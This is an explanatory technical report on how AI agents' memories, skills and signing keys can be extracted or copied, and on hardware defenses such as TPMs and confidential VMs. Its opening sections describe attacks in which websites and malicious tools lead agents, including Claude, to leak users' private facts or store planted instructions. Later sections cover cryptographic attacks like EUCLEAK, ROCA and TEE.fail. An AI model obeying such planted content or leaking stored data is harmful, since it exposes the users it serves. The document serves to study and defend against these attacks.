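Distillation takes many queries because a model can't output its weights on request. An agent's memory is easier to extract because the agent has to put stored text into the model's input to use it, and the model can repeat whatever is in its input. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) treats this as one example of how private information can leak through any output an outsider can observe.

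*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes the first systematic test, an attack called MEXTRA. The researchers attacked two agents based on GPT-4o, one that answers questions about health records and one that shops online. Each had 200 past requests in its memory. For each new request, the agent retrieved the three or four most similar past requests and gave them to the model as examples. The attacker could only send requests, and asked for those examples in a form that the agent's normal workflow could output.

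With 30 such prompts, the attacker obtained 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Agents leaked more when they had larger memories or retrieved more records at a time. Agents that measured the similarity of requests letter by letter leaked over 30% of their memory after 50 prompts, while those that compared meanings leaked over 10%.

Both agents kept every user's requests in one shared memory, which made the attack possible. Commercial systems now normally give each user a separate memory, so an attacker's questions can retrieve only the attacker's own records. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that separate memories don't protect against the tools an agent uses. An agent that books a medical appointment may send the clinic's software some of what it remembers about the patient's health. The tool's reply then becomes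 part of the agent's input, so a malicious tool can steer what the agent retrieves and sends next. In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, such a tool recovered 80.0% of the stored records when users called it without limit, and 47.0% when they called it only 20 times. To keep the attack going between calls, the tool left instructions in the agent's memory, a form of poisoning with dangers beyond copying.

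A commercial assistant had a similar weakness. In July 2026 the developer Ayush Paul reported in *The Memory Heist* that a website could make Claude reveal facts about its user. Claude's memory consisted of a daily summary, which the system added to every conversation, and a tool for searching old conversations. Anthropic had anticipated that an attacker might ask Claude to put private data into a web address and visit it, so Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it.

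The last of these rules left a gap, because the owner of a website decides what its pages link to. Paul built a site with one link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of the same kind. Claude spelled out words by choosing links, and Paul could read them in the server's log. He disguised the task as a security check on a coffee shop's site, and Claude revealed his name, employer and hometown. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches, according to Willison (2026). It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

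Paul's method was slow because it took one page visit per letter, so copying 200 kB of memory files would take about 200,000 visits. It suited short facts, which include many of the facts worth stealing.

The instructions that make a commercial agent good at its job can also leak. Developers often package them as *skills*, which are bundles of instructions, tools and reference material for one kind of task. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) found that outsiders could often extract skills easily through ordinary conversation. Defenses reduced the leakage substantially, but an attacker can try again with little effort and needs to succeed only once. However, *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) found that a weak agent may be unable to carry out a skill's procedures even with the authentic files, so a stolen skill is less useful to someone with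 a weaker model.

### How close a copy comes

A thief who loads an extracted memory into the same model the original agent used gets something very close to a clone. The result is harder to predict with a different model. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) provides some evidence on this with PAI-Bench, a benchmark of how faithfully an agent keeps to an identity written for it.

The researchers wrote 16 fictional profiles, each with a name, a "parent" (the agent it descends from), a mission, values and a form of address for its human collaborator. They installed each profile in agents running on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. The agent's software reloaded the profile at the start of every conversation. Each agent then faced 32 probes, for 1,536 responses in all. Some probes were factual questions, and others tested whether the agent acted on its values,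 rejected false claims about its origin or accepted authorized changes.

The agents knew the facts but often left them out when describing themselves in their own words:

| Fact in the profile | Present when asked directly | Present in a free self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Its parent | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| How it addresses its collaborator | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

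In a follow-up with eight profiles on Luna, no self-description contained all three facts, but seven of the eight did when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, Sol scored 85.2% overall on one half of the profiles and 81.6% on the other. Luna scored 75.2% and 72.7%, and Terra 66.0% and 66.5%. So agents with the same identity files behaved quite differently on different models. The files still matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the test, agents scored 11.3% with no identity text and 94.0% when every prompt repeated it.

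The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. When Claude Opus 5 graded the same responses for the first half of the profiles, its scores averaged 12.5 percentage points lower. Zhao and Zhao collected only one response per probe from each agent, and no human checked the grades. They also never moved a running agent from one model to another, so they did not measure how much an agent changes when its owner or a thief restarts it on a different model.

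PAI-Bench also cannot identify the original agent. It measures agreement with a written profile, so a clone made from stolen files should score as well as the agent they came from. The original may also score poorly if it describes itself badly.

### Whether a functional copy is enough

Unclonability is the guarantee that one working instance of an agent can't become two. Whether a functional copy defeats that guarantee depends on what the agent has to do to count as working.

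If an agent is valuable for what it knows, a functional copy can defeat protections against copying. A competitor who has extracted a company's secret procedure can use it, even if the original file never left a sealed chip. Likewise, a person whose private diagnosis has leaked from an agent's memory is no better off because the thief's agent has a slightly different manner. Copying a model's general abilities does only partial damage, as the Llama student's MATH scores suggest, but a competitor may need only the abilities that customers pay for.

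Digital signatures, however, are designed so that signing can't be learned from examples. A signature scheme counts as secure only if someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their own choosing still can't sign a new one. A bank that checks signatures will therefore reject an imitation of an agent, even one with all of the agent's memories and opinions.

This protection fails if the secret is text that the model can read, because an agent can disclose a password in its memory file like any other record. It also fails with people and companies that accept personal knowledge as proof of identity. Paul pointed out that the leaked facts included answers to security questions, and a thief who learns someone's hometown from an agent may be able to reset that person's password.

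## Keys that never leave a chip

An agent can use a secret key that none of its software, including its model, can read. The key stays in a security chip, which does the signing. A *trusted platform module* (TPM) is a small chip, or a protected part of the main processor, in most recent PCs. A *secure element* is the chip in a bank card, a passport or a USB security key such as a YubiKey. A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a larger and much more expensive device that companies keep in a data center or rent from a cloud provider.

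### How a chip makes a key and proves it

With a TPM, the process has four steps:

1. The agent's software requests a new signing key and lists the attributes it should have. One attribute, fixedTPM, means that the key may never leave this chip. Another means that the chip must generate the secret itself and not accept one from outside.
2. The chip generates a key pair and returns only the public key.
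3. To get a signature, the software sends a message. The chip hashes the message, signs the hash with the secret key and returns the signature.
4. If the software requests the secret key, the chip refuses. TPMs do have a command for moving a key to another chip, but it fails for any key marked fixedTPM.

A TPM has little storage, so it often keeps a random seed permanently and rebuilds a key from it when needed. The same seed and request always give the same key.

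A bank across the network sees only a public key, so it can't tell whether the key came from a chip or from ordinary software. The chip's maker therefore issues a certificate at the factory, which is a signed statement that a particular public key, the *endorsement key*, belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.

The endorsement key can decrypt but not sign, so the bank still has to connect it to the agent's signing key. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes the usual method. The bank encrypts a random number for the endorsement key and attaches the signing key's name, a hash of that key's public half and attributes. The chip decrypts the number but releases it only if a key with exactly that name is loaded in the same chip. Sending back the right number shows that the agent's signing key is in a certified chip and is marked fixedTPM.

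All this depends on an honest maker, who could also certify a key that isn't in any chip.

### Encrypting an agent's memory

Suppose an agent has 200 kB of memory files. A TPM is too slow to encrypt them itself, and it can seal at most 128 bytes at a time, so the software uses two keys.

1. The software generates a random 32-byte *data key* and encrypts the memory files with it.
2. It sends the data key to the TPM, which encrypts it under a key that never leaves the chip. This is called *wrapping*. The TPM also attaches a condition about which software must be running. The software saves the wrapped key beside the files and erases the plain one.
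3. Whenever the computer starts, each program hashes the next one before launching it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM replaces the value in a register with a hash of the old value and the new arrival. No program can set the register directly, so its final value depends on every program in the chain.
4. The agent asks the TPM to unwrap the data key. If the register has the approved value, the TPM returns the key.
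5. The software decrypts the files into ordinary memory and puts the text into its next request to the model.

A thief who copies the whole directory gets encrypted files and a wrapped key that no other chip can unwrap. Starting the stolen computer with a modified operating system produces a different register value, so the TPM will not unwrap the key.

But only the wrapping key is non-exportable here. The data key leaves the chip in step 4, and the memory is plain text from step 5 onward. Malware on the running machine can steal either one, and a thief with the 32-byte data key can decrypt every copy of the files they find. An HSM could keep the data key inside and decrypt the files itself, but it would still have to output the memory as plain text.

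The condition in step 2 covers only which software is running, so a stranger can still persuade the agent to recite its memory, and the operator can still start the agent twice. The hardware has to protect the whole running program to keep the operator from reading the memory while the agent is using it.

A software update changes the hashes, so the owner has to reset the condition before updating or keep a spare key somewhere else. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses a TPM in much this way and gives users a 48-digit recovery key, which anyone who sees it can copy.

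### Signing on an intruder's request

If the OpenClaw device key had been in a TPM, the file that malware copied in the February theft would not have contained the secret key, and the thief could not have signed as the device from another computer.

Malware that stays on the machine doesn't need the key, because it can send its own messages to the chip and pass the signatures to someone on another continent. The chip can't distinguish the malware's requests from the agent's, since both come from the same user account. Drake acknowledges this in the current version of the proposal and leaves the problem to other security measures. The owner is still better off than after a key theft, because the intruder normally can no longer sign once the malware is gone, whereas a stolen key works until every service stops accepting it.

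Some YubiKeys can be set to sign only after someone touches them, but an agent that works overnight has nobody to do that. A more practical safeguard is to let only a separate program use the key and have it check each request against rules, such as a spending limit. *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, by a contributor to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, argues for this kind of separation, in which the part of an agent that talks to the model never holds or uses credentials directly. Like NemoClaw's credential store, this protects against a misled model but not against an intruder who controls the machine.

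In September 2026, researchers at UC San Diego and the French institute Inria showed that an attacker with temporary access to a signing device can forge signatures after losing that access. They attacked RSA, a widely used system for signatures and encryption. According to *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA*, they sent 2^32 requests, about 4.3 billion, to a commercial hardware security module (HSM) with a 1024-bit key. They then used 1,380 core-years of computing over five months (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). After that, they could forge new signatures without the HSM, using about 180 core-years.

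The method never recovers the secret key, as Schneier points out in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026). The key was still non-exportable, but its owner no longer had exclusive control of the signatures. *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (Хакер, 2026) estimates that working out the key itself would have taken 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years.

The attack requires a device that signs raw numbers. RSA software normally adds *padding*, which surrounds the hash with fixed data before signing, and the researchers considered their attack impractical against padded signatures. But many HSMs and smart cards offer raw signing as an option. The researchers tested Thales Luna HSMs, both as hardware and as an online service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. An owner can turn the option off or detect the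 attack by counting requests, since 4.3 billion signatures would take 50 days at a thousand a second.

In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with the same two institutions, found that padding is weaker than people had thought. It gives no extra protection if the attacker controls about half of the padded block or more. Their attack on 1024-bit keys is 1,600 times better than the best earlier one, according to the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). Kovacs (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. Another reason the TPM keys in Drake's proposal are a poor target is that they sign 2048-bit blocks in which the hash takes up only 256 bits, far less than half.

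### EUCLEAK

A chip can also leak its key through a flaw. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on chips made by Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements.

The attack concerns ECDSA, a signature system based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number k. It publishes a number r, computed from k, along with

s = (h + r·d) / k

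where h is the hash of the message and d is the secret key. (All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public prime.) Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get the key:

d = (s·k − h) / r

To divide by k, the chip has to compute the inverse of k. Infineon's software did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm whose timing depends on the number it is inverting. To disguise k, the software first multiplied it by a random 32-bit number. Roche's *EUCLEAK* explains that the timing differences show up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions and are enough to work out the disguised number. The random multiplier has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all and check the results against the public key.

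Roche extracted the key from a YubiKey 5Ci. An attacker needs expensive equipment and a few minutes with the device, and can then build a clone that signs exactly like the original. Some websites could detect the clone by checking a signature counter. Yubico had already replaced the Infineon code in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, but owners can't update the firmware on existing YubiKeys. The flaw also affected Infineon's TPMs and, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), Yubico's small HSM.

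NinjaLab still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, which is sensible if the threat is a thief in another country. The advice is much less reassuring if the threat is the operator of the data center where the agent runs, who has unlimited time with the chip. The flaw also went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level, so a chip can pass inspection by competent evaluators and still be vulnerable.

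### Computing the key from its public half

An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the secret key. The chip can't prevent this, because N is public and the attacker never has to touch the chip.

With good random primes, factoring N takes an enormous amount of work. In 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that Infineon's chips had not been choosing good primes. To save time, their software built every prime p from the formula

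p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes. Only k and a were random, and together they had far fewer possible values than a prime of that size should have. The attack, called ROCA, took at most about 97 days on one processor core for a 1024-bit key and about 140 core-years for a 2048-bit key. Many TPMs were affected. So were some 760,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia suspended their certificates. All these chips had kept their secret keys inside, as promised.

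This kind of mistake still turns up in software. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) traced a set of weak keys to the file-transfer program CompleteFTP. A bug in its random-number function left long, regularly spaced runs of zeros in the primes, which made N easy to factor. Trail of Bits found the bug by decompiling the program. The owner of a chip can't look at the primes inside it, but both flaws leave a pattern in the public key that a test can detect.

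Short keys are weak even when the primes are good. In September 2026 the public factoring record was broken twice. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, in about two weeks. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the computation took 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost about $414,000. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Both men used AI agents to adapt existing software for GPUs, without needing a new algorithm.

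The standard formula for this algorithm's running time suggests that a 1024-bit key is about 30 times harder to break than RSA-896. That would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or a month on 11,000 GPUs, and cost some $28 million at Lu's price per GPU-day. The estimate is rough because the last stage needs a lot of memory and gets harder to spread over many machines. But Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis also thinks many organizations with data-center GPUs can now break such keys. For an attacker with many targets, DeepMind's agents also cut the average cost of each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of 30.

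A 1024-bit key is therefore too weak to protect an agent, whatever chip holds the key. By the same formula, breaking a 2048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, so this method won't work on it.

Elliptic-curve keys may have to change too. On 3 December 2026 Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, the curve that many security chips use, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The announcement followed government warnings prompted by unpublished AI discoveries. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a break of P-256. A website can switch to a new algorithm with a software update, but anyone whose chip supports only the old one has to replace the chip.

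### The Agent Identity Registry draft

Several people have proposed giving agents identities based on keys in chips. The most detailed proposal is the Agent Identity Registry System, which Christopher Drake submitted to the IETF as an Internet-Draft in 2026. Drake wants each chip to support at most one agent identity, ever, so that someone who wants a thousand identities needs a thousand chips.

To register an agent, a company called a registrar first checks the chip maker's certificate for the agent's TPM. The registrar then writes the commands that create the agent's signing key, and the agent passes them to the chip unchanged. The chip authenticates its replies with a temporary secret that only the holder of the certified endorsement key could have decrypted. The registrar therefore knows that this chip made the signing key with the attributes the registrar had specified.

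Next, the registrar hashes the public endorsement key and looks up the hash in a single worldwide index. If the chip is new, the agent gets a permanent identifier of 20 random consonants. If another identity has ever used the chip, the registrar has to refuse.

When the agent wants to use a service, it signs a challenge from its registrar and receives a token, which Drake suggests should last about five minutes. The agent has to prove that it has the key whenever it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

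Agents without a TPM can register too, with a label that tells services how much the evidence is worth:

| Tier | Where the key is | What a service can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM with a maker's certificate | The key is hard to extract, and the chip has one identity |
| Portable | A certified smart card or security key | The same, for a device that can be carried |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | The key is hard to extract if the vendor confirms it. Otherwise this is only the owner's word |
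| Virtual | A simulated TPM or a cloud key service | It depends on the cloud operator, who can create more keys |
| Declared | Ordinary software | The agent has the key, and others may have it too |

Even the top tier, which offers a key that is hard to export and an identity that costs money to obtain, doesn't prevent anyone from copying an agent. The registry counts chips and identities, not running programs. An owner could run ten copies of an agent on one computer, all getting signatures from the same TPM. Drake also allows one identity to have several chips, for backup or extra capacity, so copies on different machines could act under the same name at the same time.

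How much the hardware requirement deters people depends on the price of a chip. In a related draft, *Hardware Email Attestation*, Drake (2026) argues that the requirement makes large-scale automated email abuse uneconomic. A security key costs around $50, so a thousand identities would cost about $50,000. Most spammers couldn't afford that, but a fraudster who expects to steal millions could.

Drake has toned down the draft's claims over the year. In April, Drake wrote that the manufacturer-certified keys "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred", although EUCLEAK had been public for a year and a half. In the October version, Drake claims only strong resistance to extraction and treats the scarcity of chips as a separate matter. Drake also changed the draft's intended status from Standards Track to Experimental.

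Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one has no official standing at the IETF. No working group has adopted it, and it expires on 30 April 2027 unless Drake renews it. Drake also runs 1id.com, the registrar that has implemented the system, and calls it a beta. 1id.com does not yet use the registration procedure described above, which Drake has tried on four TPMs. The independent authority meant to oversee the worldwide index does not exist yet.

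### Why passkeys became copyable

If an agent in Drake's registry loses its only chip, it can never prove its identity again. Drake designed it this way because any exception for lost chips would also help a thief who claimed to have lost one. The owner is supposed to register a second chip in advance.

People have already tried using keys like this, and most didn't want to. A *passkey* is a key pair that replaces a password on a website. Early passkeys were stored on hardware security keys and could not leave them. An owner who lost the device was locked out of every account that had no backup, and owners who wanted a second device had to register it separately with each website.

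In 2022 Apple and Google began copying passkeys between a user's devices through their cloud services, encrypted so that the companies should not be able to read them. In 2024 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, published a draft format for moving them from one company's password manager to another's, and Apple added such transfers to the iPhone in 2025. A typical passkey's secret key is now stored in several places. Device-bound passkeys still exist. The US standards agency NIST requires a non-exportable key for its highest level of login security but accepts synchronized keys for the level below.

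Passkeys still resist phishing because the browser will use each one only on the website it belongs to. For most people, that protection matters more than whether the key can be copied. They are also far more likely to lose a phone than to have someone extract a key from it.

A second chip solves the same problem as a synchronized passkey, but without copying a secret key. Each chip has its own key, so the owner can cancel a lost chip's key without disturbing the other. A synchronized passkey is one secret key on several devices, so if one of them leaks it, the owner has to replace it on every website.

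Browser makers have moved in the opposite direction with *session cookies*, the tokens that keep a user logged in. Infostealers take these cookies because a thief who has one can skip the login, even one that requires a passkey. In 2024 Google proposed *device-bound session credentials* for Chrome. At login, the browser makes a new key pair, in a TPM if the computer has one, and the website issues a cookie that soon expires. To renew the cookie, the browser has to sign a challenge with the new private key. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires, but malware that stays on the victim's computer can keep requesting renewals.

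A non-exportable key is easy to accept here because a user who loses it only has to log in again. The same approach would suit many of an agent's credentials. An owner could keep a recoverable master key offline and use it to authorize a new chip-bound key whenever the agent moves to another machine. If a server failed, replacing its key would take a few minutes and the agent would keep its accounts.

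## Running the whole agent inside protected hardware

A security chip can hide a key from the machine's operator, but the agent's files are unencrypted in the computer's main memory while the agent works. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also shields the running program, so the agent can read and change its own memory while the operator sees only encrypted data.

Server processors offer TEEs of two sizes. Intel's SGX shields a selected part of one program, called an *enclave*. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield an entire virtual machine, called a *confidential VM*. An agent usually consists of several programs and a lot of third-party software, so it fits more easily into a confidential VM. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have a matching mode that protects the model.

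### How a confidential VM works

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which resembles Intel's in most respects. Each AMD server chip contains a small second processor that runs its own software and can't be inspected by the operator. When a confidential VM starts, this secure processor picks a random encryption key and gives it to the memory controller, the part of the chip that exchanges data with main memory. The controller encrypts everything the VM writes and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines for the operator, never gets the key.

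The operator can still save a snapshot of the VM, but the snapshot is encrypted and the key stays in the chip, so running the machine no longer lets the operator read and write the program's state. The operator might also try to confuse the program by moving its encrypted data or restoring an older page of memory, so the chip records which VM owns each page and checks the record on every access. No TEE prevents the operator from switching the machine off.

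Attestation lets someone check remotely what is running. As the VM loads, the secure processor computes a hash of its starting contents, called the *measurement*. It later signs a report containing the measurement, the chip's identity number, its firmware version and a short field that the VM can fill in. AMD certifies the signing key, which is derived from a secret fixed in the chip at the factory. The agent's owner checks AMD's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the approved software. A match shows which software started, but not that the software is safe. If someone added a back door before the software was approved, the measurements would still match.

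Sealing lets the VM keep data after it shuts down. The chip combines its fixed secret with the measurement to produce a key, so the same software on the same chip always gets the same key, and any other combination gets a different one. The owner therefore loses the data if the chip breaks, and has to prepare for every software update, as with a TPM.

Owners who want to move an agent between machines can keep the data key on their own server, which releases it to any machine with an acceptable attestation report. The agent's memory then stays secret only if nobody can forge such a report.

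### One agent from start-up to shutdown

Suppose an owner rents a confidential VM and a confidential GPU from a cloud company and runs a downloadable model on them.

1. The operator starts the VM from a disk image that contains the agent's software but no secrets. The chip measures it.
2. The VM generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into its attestation report. The owner's key server checks the report, encrypts the agent's data key and credentials for that public key, and sends them. Only this VM can decrypt them.
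3. The VM reads the agent's encrypted memory files from the operator's disk and decrypts them inside its protected memory.
4. The GPU starts in confidential mode and supplies an attestation report of its own. After a successful check, the VM and the GPU share session keys. The VM sends the model's weights and the prompt over an encrypted link, and the GPU keeps them in a region of its memory that the host computer can't read.
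5. The model decides to use a tool, such as an online calendar. The VM sends the request over an encrypted connection to the calendar company, which decrypts it.
6. At shutdown, the VM encrypts the updated memory files and writes them to the operator's disk. The chip discards the VM's key, so nobody can decrypt what is left in main memory.

The operator could start the same image twice and both VMs would pass these checks, but neither would show the operator its memory.

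State leaves the protected boundary at several points, and often in readable form:

| Where state leaves | Who receives it | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Saving files to disk | The machine's operator | File sizes and timing |
| Any network traffic | The machine's operator | Destination, timing and volume |
| A tool call | The company behind the tool | Everything the agent sends |
| A search in an outside database | The database's operator | The query, and usually the stored records |
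| A call to a rented model | The model provider | The whole prompt, with any memory in it |
| An ordinary GPU in place of a confidential one | The machine's operator | The prompt, the answer and the weights |
| The agent's answer | The user | The answer |

Rented models cause the largest of these leaks, because most agents use one. An OpenClaw agent inside a TEE would still send its persona and memory files to Anthropic or Google as part of its prompts. The TEE would hide them from the cloud company but not from the model provider. To hide them from both, the owner has to run a downloadable model on a confidential GPU, as in the example.

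Like a TPM, a TEE can't stop a stranger from persuading the agent to reveal its memory, because the protected program itself sends the data out.

### Designs for agents and their memory

In a May 2026 survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi concluded that several of the hardware parts are mature enough for specific uses, but that nobody has yet combined them into an established system for a whole agent. Most of the evidence concerns single calls to a model, and long-term memory has received much less attention. Forough and colleagues found no deployed system that protected *vector stores*, the databases in which many agents look up old records by meaning.

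Omega, one of the more complete designs, runs agents in an AMD confidential VM with an Nvidia H100 GPU. It checks each tool call against written rules inside the trusted execution environment before allowing it. It can also require attestation from the tool's server, which stops an impostor from posing as the tool. An approved tool still receives whatever the agent sends it.

Some designers put only the most sensitive parts of a model inside the TEE and leave the rest on an ordinary GPU, which is faster but can let attackers steal the model. Forough and colleagues report a 2026 attack on a popular shortcut, in which the TEE prepares its secret values once and reuses them. The attackers recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

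*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for the neglected part, the memory. It runs the databases inside an AMD confidential VM and encrypts every block before writing it to disk. A tree of hashes reveals whether the operator has put back an older version of a file. Each memory has its own key, so the system can delete a memory by destroying its key. Every copy of the encrypted record then becomes unreadable, including copies the operator made earlier, unless someone has copied the key.

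When an agent uses a rented model, MemTrust filters the text sent to the provider. The filter replaces a name such as "John Smith" with a placeholder, keeps the real name in a table inside the TEE, and restores it in the answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might still infer who or what the masked text is about. That seems likely if the provider tries to identify someone, because an agent's memory is full of projects, habits and places.

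Zhou and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 20% on business workloads. Checking the attestation adds 150 to 250 milliseconds to the first connection, after which data flows at nearly the normal speed. But encryption alone doesn't hide which records the agent looks up, so MemTrust also fetches decoy records. Even one decoy search for each real one doubles the computing work, and the 20% figure presumably leaves that out. The owner still has to trust AMD's hardware, the VM's operating system, the Python interpreter and all of MemTrust's own code.

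### The cost in speed on current GPUs

Running a model in a GPU's confidential mode now slows it only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with the mode on and off, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. A 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower in confidential mode on four of the GPUs and about 3% slower on all eight. Earlier tests on the H100 found slowdowns of 4 to 8%. With fully homomorphic encryption, by comparison, work that normally takes a fraction of a second takes minutes.

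Software that hasn't been adapted for confidential mode can lose 30 to 40% of its speed. A processor directs a GPU by sending it many small commands, and in confidential mode each one takes about 12 microseconds longer because it goes over an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program bundled the commands, the time increased only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Training slows by 10 to 13% even with good software, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt all of it.

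Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, though their result agrees with Nvidia's own. They measured only speed and assumed the mode is secure. Outsiders have trouble checking that because Nvidia publishes no full specification. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the mode works on the previous generation of GPUs from scattered sources.

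### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company showed that anyone with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could defeat these protections for under $1,000. The server's operator already has that control. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used an *interposer*, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

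An interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program regularly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an attacker who has learned the ciphertext for each can identify every later answer without decrypting it.

Chuang and colleagues used this against the Intel program that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The program signs with ECDSA, the signature system targeted in the EUCLEAK attack. Anyone who learns the random number k used in a single ECDSA signature can compute the secret key. The signing code processes k a few bits at a time, fetching one value from a short table for each group of bits. The researchers recognized the encrypted values, worked out which one the code had fetched each time, and so recovered k from a single signature.

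The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, so it wasn't missing any security updates. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign attestation reports for any software on any computer, even one without a TEE.

This defeats the second step of the agent's start-up. A dishonest operator could run the agent's software on an ordinary machine and present a forged report, and the owner's key server would send the data key. The operator could then copy the agent's memory like any other file. If the owner accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, the operator could forge the report with a key taken from another Intel server, without tampering with the one where the agent normally runs.

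The researchers showed something close to this with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. They ran two dstack applications with no protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and still passed both Intel's and Nvidia's checks. They passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't have to break the GPU, because Nvidia's scheme relies on the processor's TEE to show that the GPU and the VM belong together, and the forged Intel report removed that assurance.

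They also took secrets directly from protected memory. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, gives the same master key to the enclaves of all its validators (the computers that process transactions). The researchers read one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential VM. This attack did not expose AMD's attestation key, because the secure processor keeps it out of main memory, but it would expose an agent's own keys.

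Two similar attacks had come out a few weeks earlier. Intel distinguishes them by whether the device only listens or also interferes:

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | Secrets that repeated ciphertexts give away, including SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | The ability to read and change what an SGX enclave stores |
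| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | The same kind of secrets as WireTap, but from current servers, including TDX and SEV-SNP machines |

WireTap came from the same group as TEE.fail. Both earlier attacks needed the older DDR4 memory, so owners of newer servers could still hope they were safe until TEE.fail.

### The makers' reply

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem on existing chips. Intel's notice on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that the encryption is built into the hardware, so it can't be changed with an update.

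The first version of SGX, for personal computers, encrypted the same data differently each time, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel introduced the weakness when it gave up this varying encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers. A chip that combined varying encryption with that much memory would need a new design.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to stop. Asad and colleagues defend the makers' position. They argue that the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it not to attach devices to the memory. This distinction makes sense for some customers, because a rogue administrator can copy an ordinary VM from home with a few commands, whereas installing an interposer requires getting into the building and opening a running server.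 But a customer who relies on the distinction needs to know that the server is in a building with controlled access.

### Certifying where the machine is

An attestation report can't show whether a machine is in a data center whose operator has little reason to tamper with it, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, says that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its confidential VMs and start it on their own TDX server. The resulting report looks exactly like one from Google's data center.

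Several groups have therefore proposed adding a second certificate, in which an organization vouches for a particular machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple version in which the organization reads and signs the permanent identity number of each of its processors. Someone who receives an attestation report then also checks that the organization has signed the chip number in it. The scheme covers Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds about 5 milliseconds on Intel's TDX.

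This defense works even against an attacker with a stolen attestation key, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The attacker can forge any report, but only with the number of the server the key came from, and no trusted organization has signed that number.

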